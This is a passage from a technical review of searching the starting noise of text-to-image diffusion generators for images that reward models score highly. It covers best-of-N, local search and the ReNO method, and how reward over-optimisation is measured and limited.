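# Reward over-optimisation when searching the noise of image generators

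## Searching the starting noise for images that a reward model scores highly

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with an array of random numbers and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits a written prompt. With the same generator and prompt, one set of random numbers may give a well-composed picture and another a horse with five legs. An easy way to get better pictures is therefore to keep the generator unchanged and search for random numbers that produce them. Judging thousands of candidates by eye would take too long, so the search relies on a reward model, a program (usually a trained network) that gives each image a score meant to represent its quality.

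However, the score only approximates how good an image is, so a strong enough search can keep raising it while the image fills with artefacts or stops matching the prompt. Researchers call this over-optimisation or, more often, reward hacking.

### How noise becomes an image

Diffusion models, and the closely related flow models, learn from pictures that their developers have deliberately buried in noise. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, write such a picture as

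x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

where x_0 is the clean image and ε is Gaussian noise, an array whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As t grows, α_t shrinks and σ_t rises, until almost nothing of the image remains. A diffusion network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To make a new picture, one draws an array of pure noise (the starting noise), lets the network estimate what to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats, often about 50 times. The procedure that does this is the sampler. In most current systems the array is a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final array into pixels.

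Samplers differ in whether they add fresh noise during sampling. DDIM, a widely used sampler, has a setting η that covers both cases. At η = 0, it follows an ordinary differential equation and is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. When η is above zero, it is stochastic because it adds a new noise array at every step, and the starting noise alone no longer determines the image. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the starting noise and all the later additions as one long input. For a given prompt, this input fully determines the image, and a search can alter any part of it.

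If the starting noise has d entries and the sampler takes T steps, a deterministic sampler has d numbers to adjust, while a stochastic one, which also adds noise during sampling, has roughly T·d. Tang and colleagues point out that the best attainable score in the larger space can never be lower, because the deterministic sampler is equivalent to the stochastic one with a particular choice of added noise. The extra freedom can also raise the score in unwanted ways.

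Now let F stand for the whole route from noise z to finished image, and R for the reward model. The problem is to

maximise R(F(z)) over z

with the prompt and the generator's weights held fixed. Fine-tuning on a reward does something different: it changes the weights so that the average score rises over all starting noise. Noise search leaves the weights alone, works with whatever reward model is at hand, and pays for its gains afresh with each picture.

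The two broad approaches are gradient-based and gradient-free search. Gradient-based search works when R is differentiable, because F is itself a long chain of differentiable operations. The chain rule then gives the direction in which a small change to each entry of z would raise the score, and the search takes a step in that direction and repeats. Gradient-free search (or black-box search) needs only the scores. It tries different noises, scores the finished images and keeps or recombines the best. Its simplest form, best-of-N, draws N independent noises and keeps the image with the highest score. A convenient measure of compute for both approaches is the number of reward evaluations, each of which scores one finished image once. This count understates the compute used by gradient-based search, because each step also runs the calculation backwards through the sampler.

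Gradient-based search of the starting noise dates from 2023, when Wallace, Gokul and colleagues introduced DOODL in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. By their own account, they were the first to optimise the starting noise of a diffusion model directly. Their main obstacle was memory. Backpropagating through 50 steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which they put at nearly a terabyte, so they used an invertible sampler that can recompute those results during the backward pass.

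### Typical noise

After every update, DOODL also rescales the noise to its original length (Euclidean norm), because Gaussian noise vectors with many entries nearly all have about the same length.

SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, starts from an array of 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 entries. The square of each entry averages 1, so the squared length of the array averages 65,536 and the length is close to √65,536 = 256. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2 × 65,536) ≈ 362, which corresponds to only about 0.7 in the length, so practically every draw has a length between 253 and 259.

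And yet the single most probable point of a Gaussian, measured by density, is the array of all zeros. The two facts fit together because there is almost no room near zero and a vast amount of room further out. Eyring and colleagues use a formula for the log-likelihood of a given length that shows the trade, up to a constant:

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

The first term grows with the surface area of the sphere of vectors of that length, and the second accounts for the fall in density as length increases. The derivative is zero at the peak, √(d − 1), which for SDXL is 256 to two decimal places. A length of 250 is only about two per cent shorter, but under the formula it is more than 10¹⁵ times less likely than 256.

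Noise can have the right length and still be atypical. For example, an array in which every entry equals 1 has a length of exactly 256, but no Gaussian draw will look like it. The entries of typical noise also average close to zero and show no pattern. Tang and colleagues attribute many failures of noise search to noise that has lost these properties, because the network has trained only on Gaussian noise and its estimates can be badly wrong on arrays unlike those it trained on. DOODL's rescaling corrects only the length, but Wallace and colleagues also took other precautions, such as clipping large gradients and mixing in a little fresh noise at each update.

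### The reward models

Most of the scores in this literature derive from CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned images on the web to represent pictures and texts as vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed *CLIPScore* to grade captions of a given photograph. It takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, sets any negative value to zero and multiplies by 2.5. Noise search instead holds the text fixed and varies the picture. Papers on image generation often leave out the factor of 2.5, so "CLIP scores" from different papers may not be on the same scale. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, reports plain CLIP values of 0.20 to 0.28 for six generators.

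The Aesthetic Score comes from LAION, the non-profit whose image collections were used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. It is a small network whose only input is CLIP's vector for the image, so the prompt does not affect the score. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network was trained on 428,632 images rated from 1 to 10. About 60 per cent were entries from an online photography competition, and most of the rest were AI-generated. LAION's founder chose the design largely by looking at the results. Researchers commonly use 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

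The same audit shows that this measure of quality is narrow. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, 208 scored 6.5 or more, compared with only one of 762 works by Picasso. A search that maximises this score for the prompt "a cubist portrait" would probably make the picture less cubist.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on people's preferences between images for the same prompt. Training pushes the score of the preferred image above that of the other. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so the absolute numbers mean little by themselves.

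In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore on 583,747 choices by users of a web application, who judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people, who made 798,090 choices among the output of nine generators and some real photographs. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on 136,892 expert comparisons over 8,878 prompts. They built it on BLIP, another network for images and text, after finding that BLIP did better than CLIP in their trials.

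| Reward | Underlying network | Uses the prompt | Usual values | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | yes | cosine of about 0 to 0.4, or 0 to 1 after the factor of 2.5 | yes |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | no | scale of 1 to 10; medians of 4.3 to 5.7 across departments of the Metropolitan Museum | yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | no fixed scale; only differences count | yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | cosine × 100; averages of 23 to 28 per generator | yes |
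| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | averages of −1.24 to 0.54 per generator | yes |
| Brightness | none | no | average of all pixel values | yes |
| Darkness | none | no | brightness with the sign reversed | yes |
| JPEG compressibility | none | no | higher for a smaller compressed file | no |

A small difference in HPSv2 score can reflect a large difference between image generators. On prompts for animation-style pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 27.26 and the best generator in Wu and colleagues' comparison averaged 28.24, so about one point separated an early model from the strongest of its successors in 2023.

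The last three rows are test rewards that nobody treats as measures of quality. They are useful because anyone can see the outcome in the image. If the prompt asks for a black animal and the reward is brightness, the animal's colour shows whether the prompt or the reward had more influence. JPEG compressibility is also harder to optimise because the compression program provides no derivative, so a gradient-based search has to estimate one from scores. The same is true of a reward model behind a company's online interface that returns only numbers.

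PickScore, a learned reward, matched users' own choices 70.5 per cent of the time on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Human annotators who had not written the prompts scored 68.0 per cent, while the Aesthetic Score and random guessing both scored 56.8. On a different test set, ImageReward reached 65.1 per cent, about the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another. This accuracy is respectable for ranking generators, where errors on single images tend to average out. They don't average out in a search, which selects individual images with high scores and can't distinguish those that deserve their scores from those scored too highly. Some of the errors are also systematic. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, compared with plain CLIP, often favoured the more attractive picture, at times at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

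### What over-optimisation looks like

Over-optimisation means that a search raises the score it is maximising, its target reward, while what that score is meant to measure gets worse. Papers use "reward hacking" more loosely. Eyring and colleagues use it to mean a high score for an undesirable image. Tang and colleagues distinguish images that exploit a shortcut in the reward but still look like the generator's ordinary output from images that the generator would almost never have produced. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term mainly for a generator that has narrowed to a handful of pictures.

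These usages cover different kinds of damage. One is a loss of perceptual quality, meaning the picture looks less natural to people or has more artefacts. Jena and colleagues mention oversaturated textures as a common symptom. Another is a loss of prompt adherence, which can happen even when the picture still looks good. For example, when Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and followed the gradient of a brightness reward for 50 steps, the duck turned white.

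Loss of diversity is harder to notice because no single image shows it. It appears when searches from different starting noises end in nearly the same image. Jena and colleagues' evidence comes from fine-tuning, but their argument is general. An average score cannot exceed the score of the best image, so a generator that maximises only the average will produce that one image every time. They conclude that reward hacking follows from the objective and would occur with any reward, whereas Eyring and colleagues attribute it to deficiencies in the reward models.

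The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A flawless reward would still reduce the variety of the output, but it would not give high scores to artefacts or white ducks. Noise search also need not collapse to one picture in practice. A search that always found the best possible noise would return the same image from every start, but one that stops after a few dozen steps may still be near where it began.

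Drift (movement away from the range of images that the unmodified generator produces) often accompanies the damage but is not itself damage. High-scoring images are unusual by definition, so any successful search will drift somewhat.

### Ways of detecting it

The easiest test is a cross-reward check, which scores the searched images with reward models that the search did not use. If the target reward rises while the others fall, something has probably gone wrong. If they all rise, the result is harder to interpret, because four of the five learned rewards are built on CLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP models of the same size. ImageReward is more independent, although it and HPSv2 both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users. Wallace and colleagues faced this problem early on when they guided their search with one CLIP model and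 checked it with another. They judged the two models independent enough, despite some overlap in training data.

The most direct test is to show people a searched image and an ordinary one for the same prompt and ask which they prefer, or which fits the prompt better. This is slow and expensive, and because raters disagree, it takes many pairs to establish a small difference.

A vision-language model, which takes an image and text and can answer questions about them, may substitute for human judges. Tang and colleagues used the image-text matching score of one such model to check whether their optimised images still matched the prompt. Using a model is much cheaper than using a panel of people, but like the reward model, it is a trained network that makes errors.

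Finally, one can measure the distance between two distributions of images. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of the features that a recognition network extracts from two sets of images. FID ignores the prompts. It is a reasonable gauge of drift but has a poor record as a gauge of quality. When Kirstain and colleagues had people compare the output of nine generators, ranking by FID correlated with the human judgements at −0.900, close to the reverse order. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 across six generators. Jena and colleagues add that a distance of this kind penalises every shift in the images, including the shift the reward was meant to produce.

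## Best-of-N and local random search: gains and losses without gradients

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested three gradient-free searches in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Giving a diffusion model more sampling steps stops helping after a few dozen, so they asked whether using the extra compute to try other noises would help more. It did, but some measures got worse. They call the reward models "verifiers" and overfitting to one verifier's biases "verifier hacking".

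### Three search procedures

Random search is their name for best-of-N, here with a deterministic sampler. Ma and colleagues tried values of N from 2 to 256.

Zero-order search looks for improvements close to a current noise, which they call the pivot:

1. Draw a random Gaussian noise as the pivot.
2. Choose N other noises at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
3. Turn each of them into an image and score it.
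4. Make the noise with the highest score the new pivot, and return to step 2.

Here N is small, often 2 or 4, and any extra compute goes to more rounds. Comparing a few neighbours gives a rough estimate of the gradient's direction.

Search over paths also changes the noise partway through sampling:

1. Draw N starting noises and run the sampler on each until a noise level σ remains.
2. Make M copies of each unfinished image and add different fresh noise to every copy, which raises the noise level by Δf.
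3. Run the sampler on each copy until the level has fallen by Δb, score the results and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then keep the best of the final N images.

Δb has to be larger than Δf, or the search would never finish. With the usual settings (σ = 0.11, Δf = 0.78, Δb = 0.81), the first round raises the noise level of an almost finished image from 0.11 to 0.89, then lowers it to 0.08. Reward models do badly on noisy images, so step 3 scores the network's current estimate of the clean image instead.

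### Better images but less variety on ImageNet

The first experiments used SiT-XL, a model that generates images of a requested class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each candidate image took 50 evaluations of the network, and the final image, made from the winning noise, took 250. Ma and colleagues used two classifiers as rewards, one based on CLIP and the other on DINO, a network trained on images without captions. The search kept the candidate that the classifier scored highest for the requested class.

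They then evaluated sets of 50,000 images. As the search grew, the Inception Score kept rising, which roughly means that a separate classifier recognised the images with more confidence, but past a certain point FID got worse. To find out why, they measured precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones). Precision rose and recall fell, so the individual images were improving while the set covered less of the range of real images.

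This is a loss of diversity, not of perceptual quality. Ma and colleagues attribute it to scoring each image on its own. For example, a search for huskies that always keeps the most recognisable husky will keep returning similar dogs. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used FID as the reward and chose images by their effect on the statistics of the whole set, FID improved substantially. This isn't a practical method, since it selects images using the same measure used to evaluate them, but it shows that best-of-N can preserve variety if the score takes variety into account. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) builds this into the objective by requiring a minimum reward from every image and a minimum diversity from the batch.

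Zero-order search and search over paths lost less variety than random search. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that random search can pick from the whole noise space and so converges quickly on whatever scores well under the reward, whereas a local search stays near its random start. In zero-order search, a wider neighbourhood gave the best Inception Score of the three widths they tried, but FID began to rise after about 1,000 network evaluations, or roughly 15 candidate images plus the final one.

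It is hard to tell from this whether staying local itself protects against over-optimisation. Local search may simply be a weaker optimiser, and a search that gains less usually does less damage. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the methods at the same target score, not only at the same compute.

Ma and colleagues also followed the gradient of the DINO reward, rescaling the noise to its usual length after each update, as DOODL does. Counting one gradient step as three ordinary passes, they found that gradient search improved faster at first but had no significant lead over zero-order search as compute grew.

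### Aesthetic Score against CLIPScore

For text prompts, the generator was FLUX.1-dev and the main test was DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Each image takes 30 network evaluations, so the budget of 2,880 allowed random search to score 96 images per prompt. The table shows average scores for the images the search kept. CLIPScore here includes the factor of 2.5, and the last column is an overall grade out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that was not used in the search.

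| Reward used to select | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for either the Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore lowered the other. This is probably because the Aesthetic Score is computed without the prompt and tends to be high for stylised pictures, while CLIPScore depends little on how attractive a picture is. A cross-reward check can therefore reveal a trade-off even between two rewards built on the same CLIP network, if they measure different things.

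The losses were small, about 2 to 3 per cent, and Gemini graded the selected images higher than the ordinary ones in every case. So with 96 candidates, best-of-N specialised in whatever the reward measured, but the images did not collapse.

Random search also beat both local searches here. It had the highest Gemini grade with all four selection rules, and with ImageReward as the target it reached 1.58, against 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths. In some cases the local methods lowered the other scores slightly less, but they also raised the target score less. With CLIPScore as the target, the Aesthetic Score fell to 5.72 and 5.71 for the local methods and to 5.68 for random search. None of these metrics measures variety, on which the local methods did better on ImageNet.

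Prompt adherence suffered more visibly on T2I-CompBench, whose automatic tests check whether an image has the requested colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. With 64 candidates per image, selecting for the Aesthetic Score lowered results in five of the six categories, most of all in texture, which fell from 0.629 to 0.583. Selecting for ImageReward gave the best result in all six and raised texture to 0.736. The tests for colour, shape and texture may favour ImageReward, because they use a BLIP model and ImageReward is built on BLIP, but it also came first on positions and numbers, which a separate object detector checks. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that, for best-of-195 with a different type of generator, ImageReward and a large vision-language model gave the best results and the least hacking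 on compositional prompts.

### Can another model judge the selected images?

Ma and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images, so their results depend heavily on Gemini's grades. Each grade averages scores for five aspects, which improved unevenly. After 64 rounds of random search with the ensemble, originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4 and accuracy to the prompt from 89.4 to 93.8, but visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6. Without any search, PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, scored slightly higher than FLUX on Gemini's grades (84.67 against 84.29) but much lower on ImageReward (0.70 against 0.97).

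Using one model to check the choices of another has a more general problem. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had a vision-language model pick the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. People then judged whether the selected images were correct and, for comparison, did the same for single images from a version of the generator fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. A second vision-language model, from a different family, accepted 34.7 per cent of the selected images that people considered wrong, but only 18.8 per cent of the wrong images from the fine-tuned generator.

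Bhatnagar's explanation is that the first model had chosen each image over 15 others, so any mistakes left in it tended to be ones that such models miss. A judge can therefore be accurate on random images but overrate images that a similar model has selected. Gemini may also have overrated Ma and colleagues' images, but nobody has measured whether it did.

The same experiment shows how much best-of-N depends on the reward. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges agreed that it was. Single images were correct for 41.2 per cent of prompts, and at least one of 16 was correct for 75.6 per cent. Selecting from those 16, the vision-language model picked a correct image for 58.8 per cent of prompts, CLIPScore for 47.2 and PickScore for 46.5, so the reward models often missed a correct image that the generator had produced. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 raised the vision-language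 model's result only to 60.3 per cent.

### Averaging the ranks of several rewards

The ensemble in the table ranks the candidates by each of the three rewards separately and keeps the image with the best average rank. It uses ranks because the three scores have different scales. Suppose that one of 96 candidates ranks first on the Aesthetic Score, 80th on CLIPScore and 60th on ImageReward. Its average rank is 47, so it loses to a candidate that ranks about tenth on all three. An image that scores well only because of flaws in one reward therefore can't win unless the other rewards share those flaws.

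The ensemble raised both the Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore on DrawBench, removing the conflict between them. But it achieved only 46 per cent of the improvement in Aesthetic Score that a dedicated search did, 55 per cent for CLIPScore and 72 per cent for ImageReward.

However, three of the four columns are not independent evidence, because the ensemble used those scores to select the images. *Flash-BoN* (2026) shows the risk with a case in which ImageReward both selects and grades the images, and its grades overstate their quality. The Gemini grade is the only one not used for selection, and the ensemble scored highest on it.

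On T2I-CompBench the ensemble came second to ImageReward in every category. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the Aesthetic Score, which makes up a third of the average but is a poor measure of whether the image follows the prompt. An ensemble helps when its members measure what the task requires, and an irrelevant member makes it worse. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight rewards and another type of generator. The ensemble usually came second on each individual measure and had the best average ranking.

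Over-optimisation can start early when the reward is narrow. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025) applies best-of-N and zero-order search to restoring the missing high frequencies in recordings. With a single reward for sound quality or for similarity to the speaker's voice, word error rate improved little further, or even got worse, beyond about 8 to 16 candidates. An ensemble of three rewards did better, but one of the three was word error rate itself, so part of that improvement came from selecting directly on the metric.

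### How far best-of-N can move the images

Best-of-N can only return an image that the generator produced from an ordinary random draw, a safeguard that most other searches lack. Selection changes the distribution of images by an amount that can be calculated, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an image's probability with selection to its probability without, averaged over the selected images. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

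Fix a prompt, and let u(x) be the probability that an ordinary image scores no higher than image x. If no two images have exactly the same score, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for ordinary images. The best of N images has a u below t only if all N of them do, which has probability t^N. The density of u for the selected image is the derivative of this, N t^(N−1). Selection therefore makes image x

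N · u(x)^(N−1)

times as likely as it was before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected images gives

KL = ∫₀¹ N t^(N−1) log(N t^(N−1)) dt = log N + (N − 1) ∫₀¹ N t^(N−1) log t dt

The last integral equals −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence may be smaller than the formula gives if scores can tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula, which earlier papers on language models had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a generator has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large N becomes. The proof covers a finite number of possible outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends it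 to continuous outputs, such as those of a diffusion model.

| N | Bound on KL (nats) | Most that the average score can rise (standard deviations) | Highest possible chance of outscoring one ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.93 | 2.42 | 98.0% |
| 200 | 4.30 | 2.93 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 99.9% |

The third column, √(2 × KL), follows from a result by Mroueh and assumes that the distribution of scores has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The last column, N/(N + 1), is a bound from Beirami and colleagues. The middle row is the budget used to compare best-of-N on SDXL with Spectral Evolution Search, a later method that searches only the slowly varying part of the noise. Going from 50 candidates to 1,000 takes twenty times as much compute and raises the upper bound on the average score by only about one standard deviation.

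The ratio N · u(x)^(N−1) is never more than N, so best-of-N can make any kind of image at most N times as likely. If the generator produces a garbled image once in 100,000 draws, best-of-200 will return one at most once in 500 searches, even if the reward model gives garbled images its highest scores. Ma and colleagues make this point informally when they contrast search with fine-tuning on the Aesthetic Score or CLIP, which changes the generator's weights and so can collapse its output.

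But an ordinary sample from the generator may still be a bad picture. Suppose that one image in 100 has a garish style that the reward model scores above everything else. The chance that 200 draws include at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, so a fault that was rare before the search now appears in most of the output. Diversity can also disappear within the bound. Half of the time, the image that best-of-200 returns comes from the top 0.35 per cent of the generator's output by score, and if those images look alike, the results will too.

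### Why the bound does not cover zero-order search

The derivation requires N independent draws from the generator's usual noise distribution and a single selection at the end. Zero-order search meets these conditions only in its first step. After that, each round draws candidates around the noise selected in the previous one. Dozens of small improvements, each easy to find, can add up to a noise that independent draws would practically never produce. The total number of images scored therefore cannot simply be used as N in the formula.

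A looser bound holds if the random steps, without selection, would leave the noise Gaussian. Each round can then add at most the best-of-N amount for the number of candidates in that round. For two candidates, this is log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats. A search that scores 96 images in 48 rounds of two can therefore drift by up to 9.3 nats, compared with 3.57 for best-of-96, though the real drift may be far smaller with short steps. Search over paths is also not covered by the single-selection bound, because it selects again among its survivors after every round of fresh noise.

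## ReNO: gradient ascent on a one-step image generator

Best-of-N and zero-order search use only the scores of finished images. ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization), which Eyring and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, also uses the reward's gradient. DOODL had already done this with a 50-step sampler, but it took about 20 minutes per image. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds because it uses generators that make an image in one step.

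### Why one step helps

By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the starting noise is a product of derivatives, one for each stage between the noise and the score. A 50-step sampler contributes 50 large matrices to that product. If every step multiplied a small change by 1.2, the change would grow by a factor of about 9,000 over the 50 steps. If every step multiplied it by 0.8, it would shrink by a factor of about 70,000. Real steps stretch some directions and shrink others, so the gradient can be enormous in a few directions and close to zero in the rest. A one-step generator contributes only one such matrix, and the computer has to store the intermediate results of only one pass.

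One-step generators are made by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce in one step what a slower model produces in many. SD-Turbo, for example, is distilled from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL-Turbo and HyperSDXL from SDXL.

Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with DOODL using CLIPScore as the only reward and 50 prompts each for colour, shape and texture. DOODL, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, needed 20 minutes and 40 GB of GPU memory per image and raised CLIPScore by 0.03. ReNO, on SD-Turbo, needed 10 seconds and 10 GB and raised it by 0.12. The gap is very large, but the generators differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. The gap also matters for over-optimisation, because a gradient that reaches the noise intact lets the search efficiently exploit a reward's flaws as well as find better pictures.

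### The search procedure

1. Draw a Gaussian starting noise z.
2. Generate the image and compute R = ImageReward + CLIPScore + 5 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × PickScore. (HPSv2 is the plain cosine here, without the factor of 100.)
3. Compute the gradient of R + 0.01 K(z), where K is a term that favours noise of typical length. If the gradient is longer than 0.1, shorten it to 0.1.
4. Multiply it by a learning rate (5 for most of the generators), add nine-tenths of the previous update, and move the noise by the result.
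5. Return to step 2. After 50 rounds, output the image with the highest R so far.

The clipping in step 3 keeps each update small. A clipped gradient moves the noise by at most 0.5, and the momentum in step 4 can increase this to at most 5. For comparison, the noise for a 512 × 512 image in SD-Turbo has 16,384 entries and a typical length of 128. Clipping slows the search but doesn't keep it near the starting noise, since 50 updates in the same direction could still move the noise a distance of about 200, more than the typical distance between two independent draws (about 181). In practice the updates don't all point in the same direction, and Eyring and colleagues observe that the final image still shares many details with the first.

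Stopping after 50 rounds is a precaution, because Eyring and colleagues expect the noise with the highest possible reward to exploit the reward models. They illustrate the effect of further rounds with a reward for pixels of a single colour, where the search first recoloured the car specified in the prompt and then began recolouring the background. Step 5 does not protect against this exploitation, since it chooses among the 50 images by the same R that the search has been increasing.

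### The length penalty

The term K is the log-likelihood of the noise's length, (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2, from the discussion of typical noise. It is greatest at a length of √(d − 1), or 128.0 for SD-Turbo, so it penalises longer or shorter noise in the objective.

Its gradient with respect to the whole array is

∇K = ((d − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) z

which always points along z. The penalty can therefore stretch or shrink the array but can't remove a pattern from it, which is why Tang and colleagues use a different penalty.

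Eyring and colleagues report no experiment without the penalty, but two later papers do. One is *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), which extends ReNO and shows images for two prompts with and without the penalty. The images stayed clean with the penalty but grew noisier and more saturated over successive rounds without it. Two prompts are too few to show how common the problem is.

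Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, measured reward over-optimisation over 500 rounds on a one-step FLUX model. When the Aesthetic Score was the only reward and there was no penalty, that score kept rising while HPSv2 and ImageReward, which the search did not use, steadily fell, and the images developed cartoon-like artefacts. Their own penalty, which also constrains the noise's frequency spectrum, gave better results than ReNO's.

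However, the outcome depended on the reward. With PickScore as the target, scores improved at first and then levelled off, both in runs without a penalty and in runs with only the length penalty. Hwang and colleagues used ReNO's penalty but not its four rewards or its limit of 50 rounds, so their experiment shows what the penalty does by itself under heavy optimisation.

### Results on the models of 2024

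The table gives ReNO's results on two benchmarks of prompt adherence. GenEval uses an object detector to check which objects are in an image and their number, colour and position. The colour results come from T2I-CompBench. Times are for one image on an A100 GPU.

| Generator | GenEval, before and after | Colour, before and after | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 20 s | 15 GB |
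| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.78 | 30 s | 21 GB |
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.64 | 25 s | 25 GB |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 50 s | 39 GB |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.80 | 30 s | 50 GB |

For comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3, which were among the strongest generators of the time, scored 0.68 and 0.67 on GenEval. The figures show how much the search added to 2024 models but are of little use for comparing those models with today's. The GenEval gains are more convincing than those on the BLIP-based colour test, which may favour ImageReward.

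Neither benchmark measures perceptual quality, so the user study is better evidence about over-optimisation. Eyring and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of images for about 1,000 prompts and asked which they would rather get. People chose SD-Turbo with ReNO over plain SD-Turbo 77 per cent of the time and over the 50-step SDXL more than 60 per cent of the time. HyperSDXL with ReNO narrowly beat Stable Diffusion 3, winning 54 per cent of comparisons. The preference was stronger for looks than for faithfulness to the prompt. One would expect the opposite if the search had sacrificed visual quality to follow the prompt more closely. Eyring and colleagues caution that such studies can be noisy.

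ReNO also made SD-Turbo's images more varied. Across 50 starting noises per prompt, the average similarity between images, measured with DINO features, fell from 0.770 to 0.712, though plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still more varied at 0.623. Eyring and colleagues suggest that the search adds structure to the noise and moves it away from the zero mean of a Gaussian. If they are right, the extra variety comes from noise becoming atypical in a way the length penalty can't correct.

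The search is still slow compared with the fraction of a second that SD-Turbo needs for an ordinary image. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) and *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) both try to avoid searching for each new image by training a network in advance to supply improved noise.

### One reward or several

Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with every combination of the four rewards. Some of the results are below. None of these searches used the Aesthetic Score.

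| Rewards in the search | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.689 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 5.73 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

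When used alone, CLIPScore and ImageReward each improved prompt adherence but lowered the Aesthetic Score. Combining all four rewards improved both, but ImageReward alone achieved more than 90 per cent of the gain in colour, shape and texture. The other three mainly restored the Aesthetic Score.

The comparison with DOODL shows more clearly that a target can mislead. Searching with CLIPScore alone gave a CLIPScore of 0.483 and colour accuracy of 70.1 per cent. Searching with all four rewards gave a lower CLIPScore, 0.437, but colour accuracy of 82.1 per cent, so the images with the higher CLIPScore followed the prompt less well. Eyring and colleagues also tried the Aesthetic Score as a target and found that scores rose without the images always looking better. They suspect that a reward that ignores the prompt is easier to exploit.

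### When a combination protects against over-optimisation

ReNO argues for combining reward models because each was trained on different prompts and preferences, so they should have different weaknesses.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that each of n rewards equals the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average has variance

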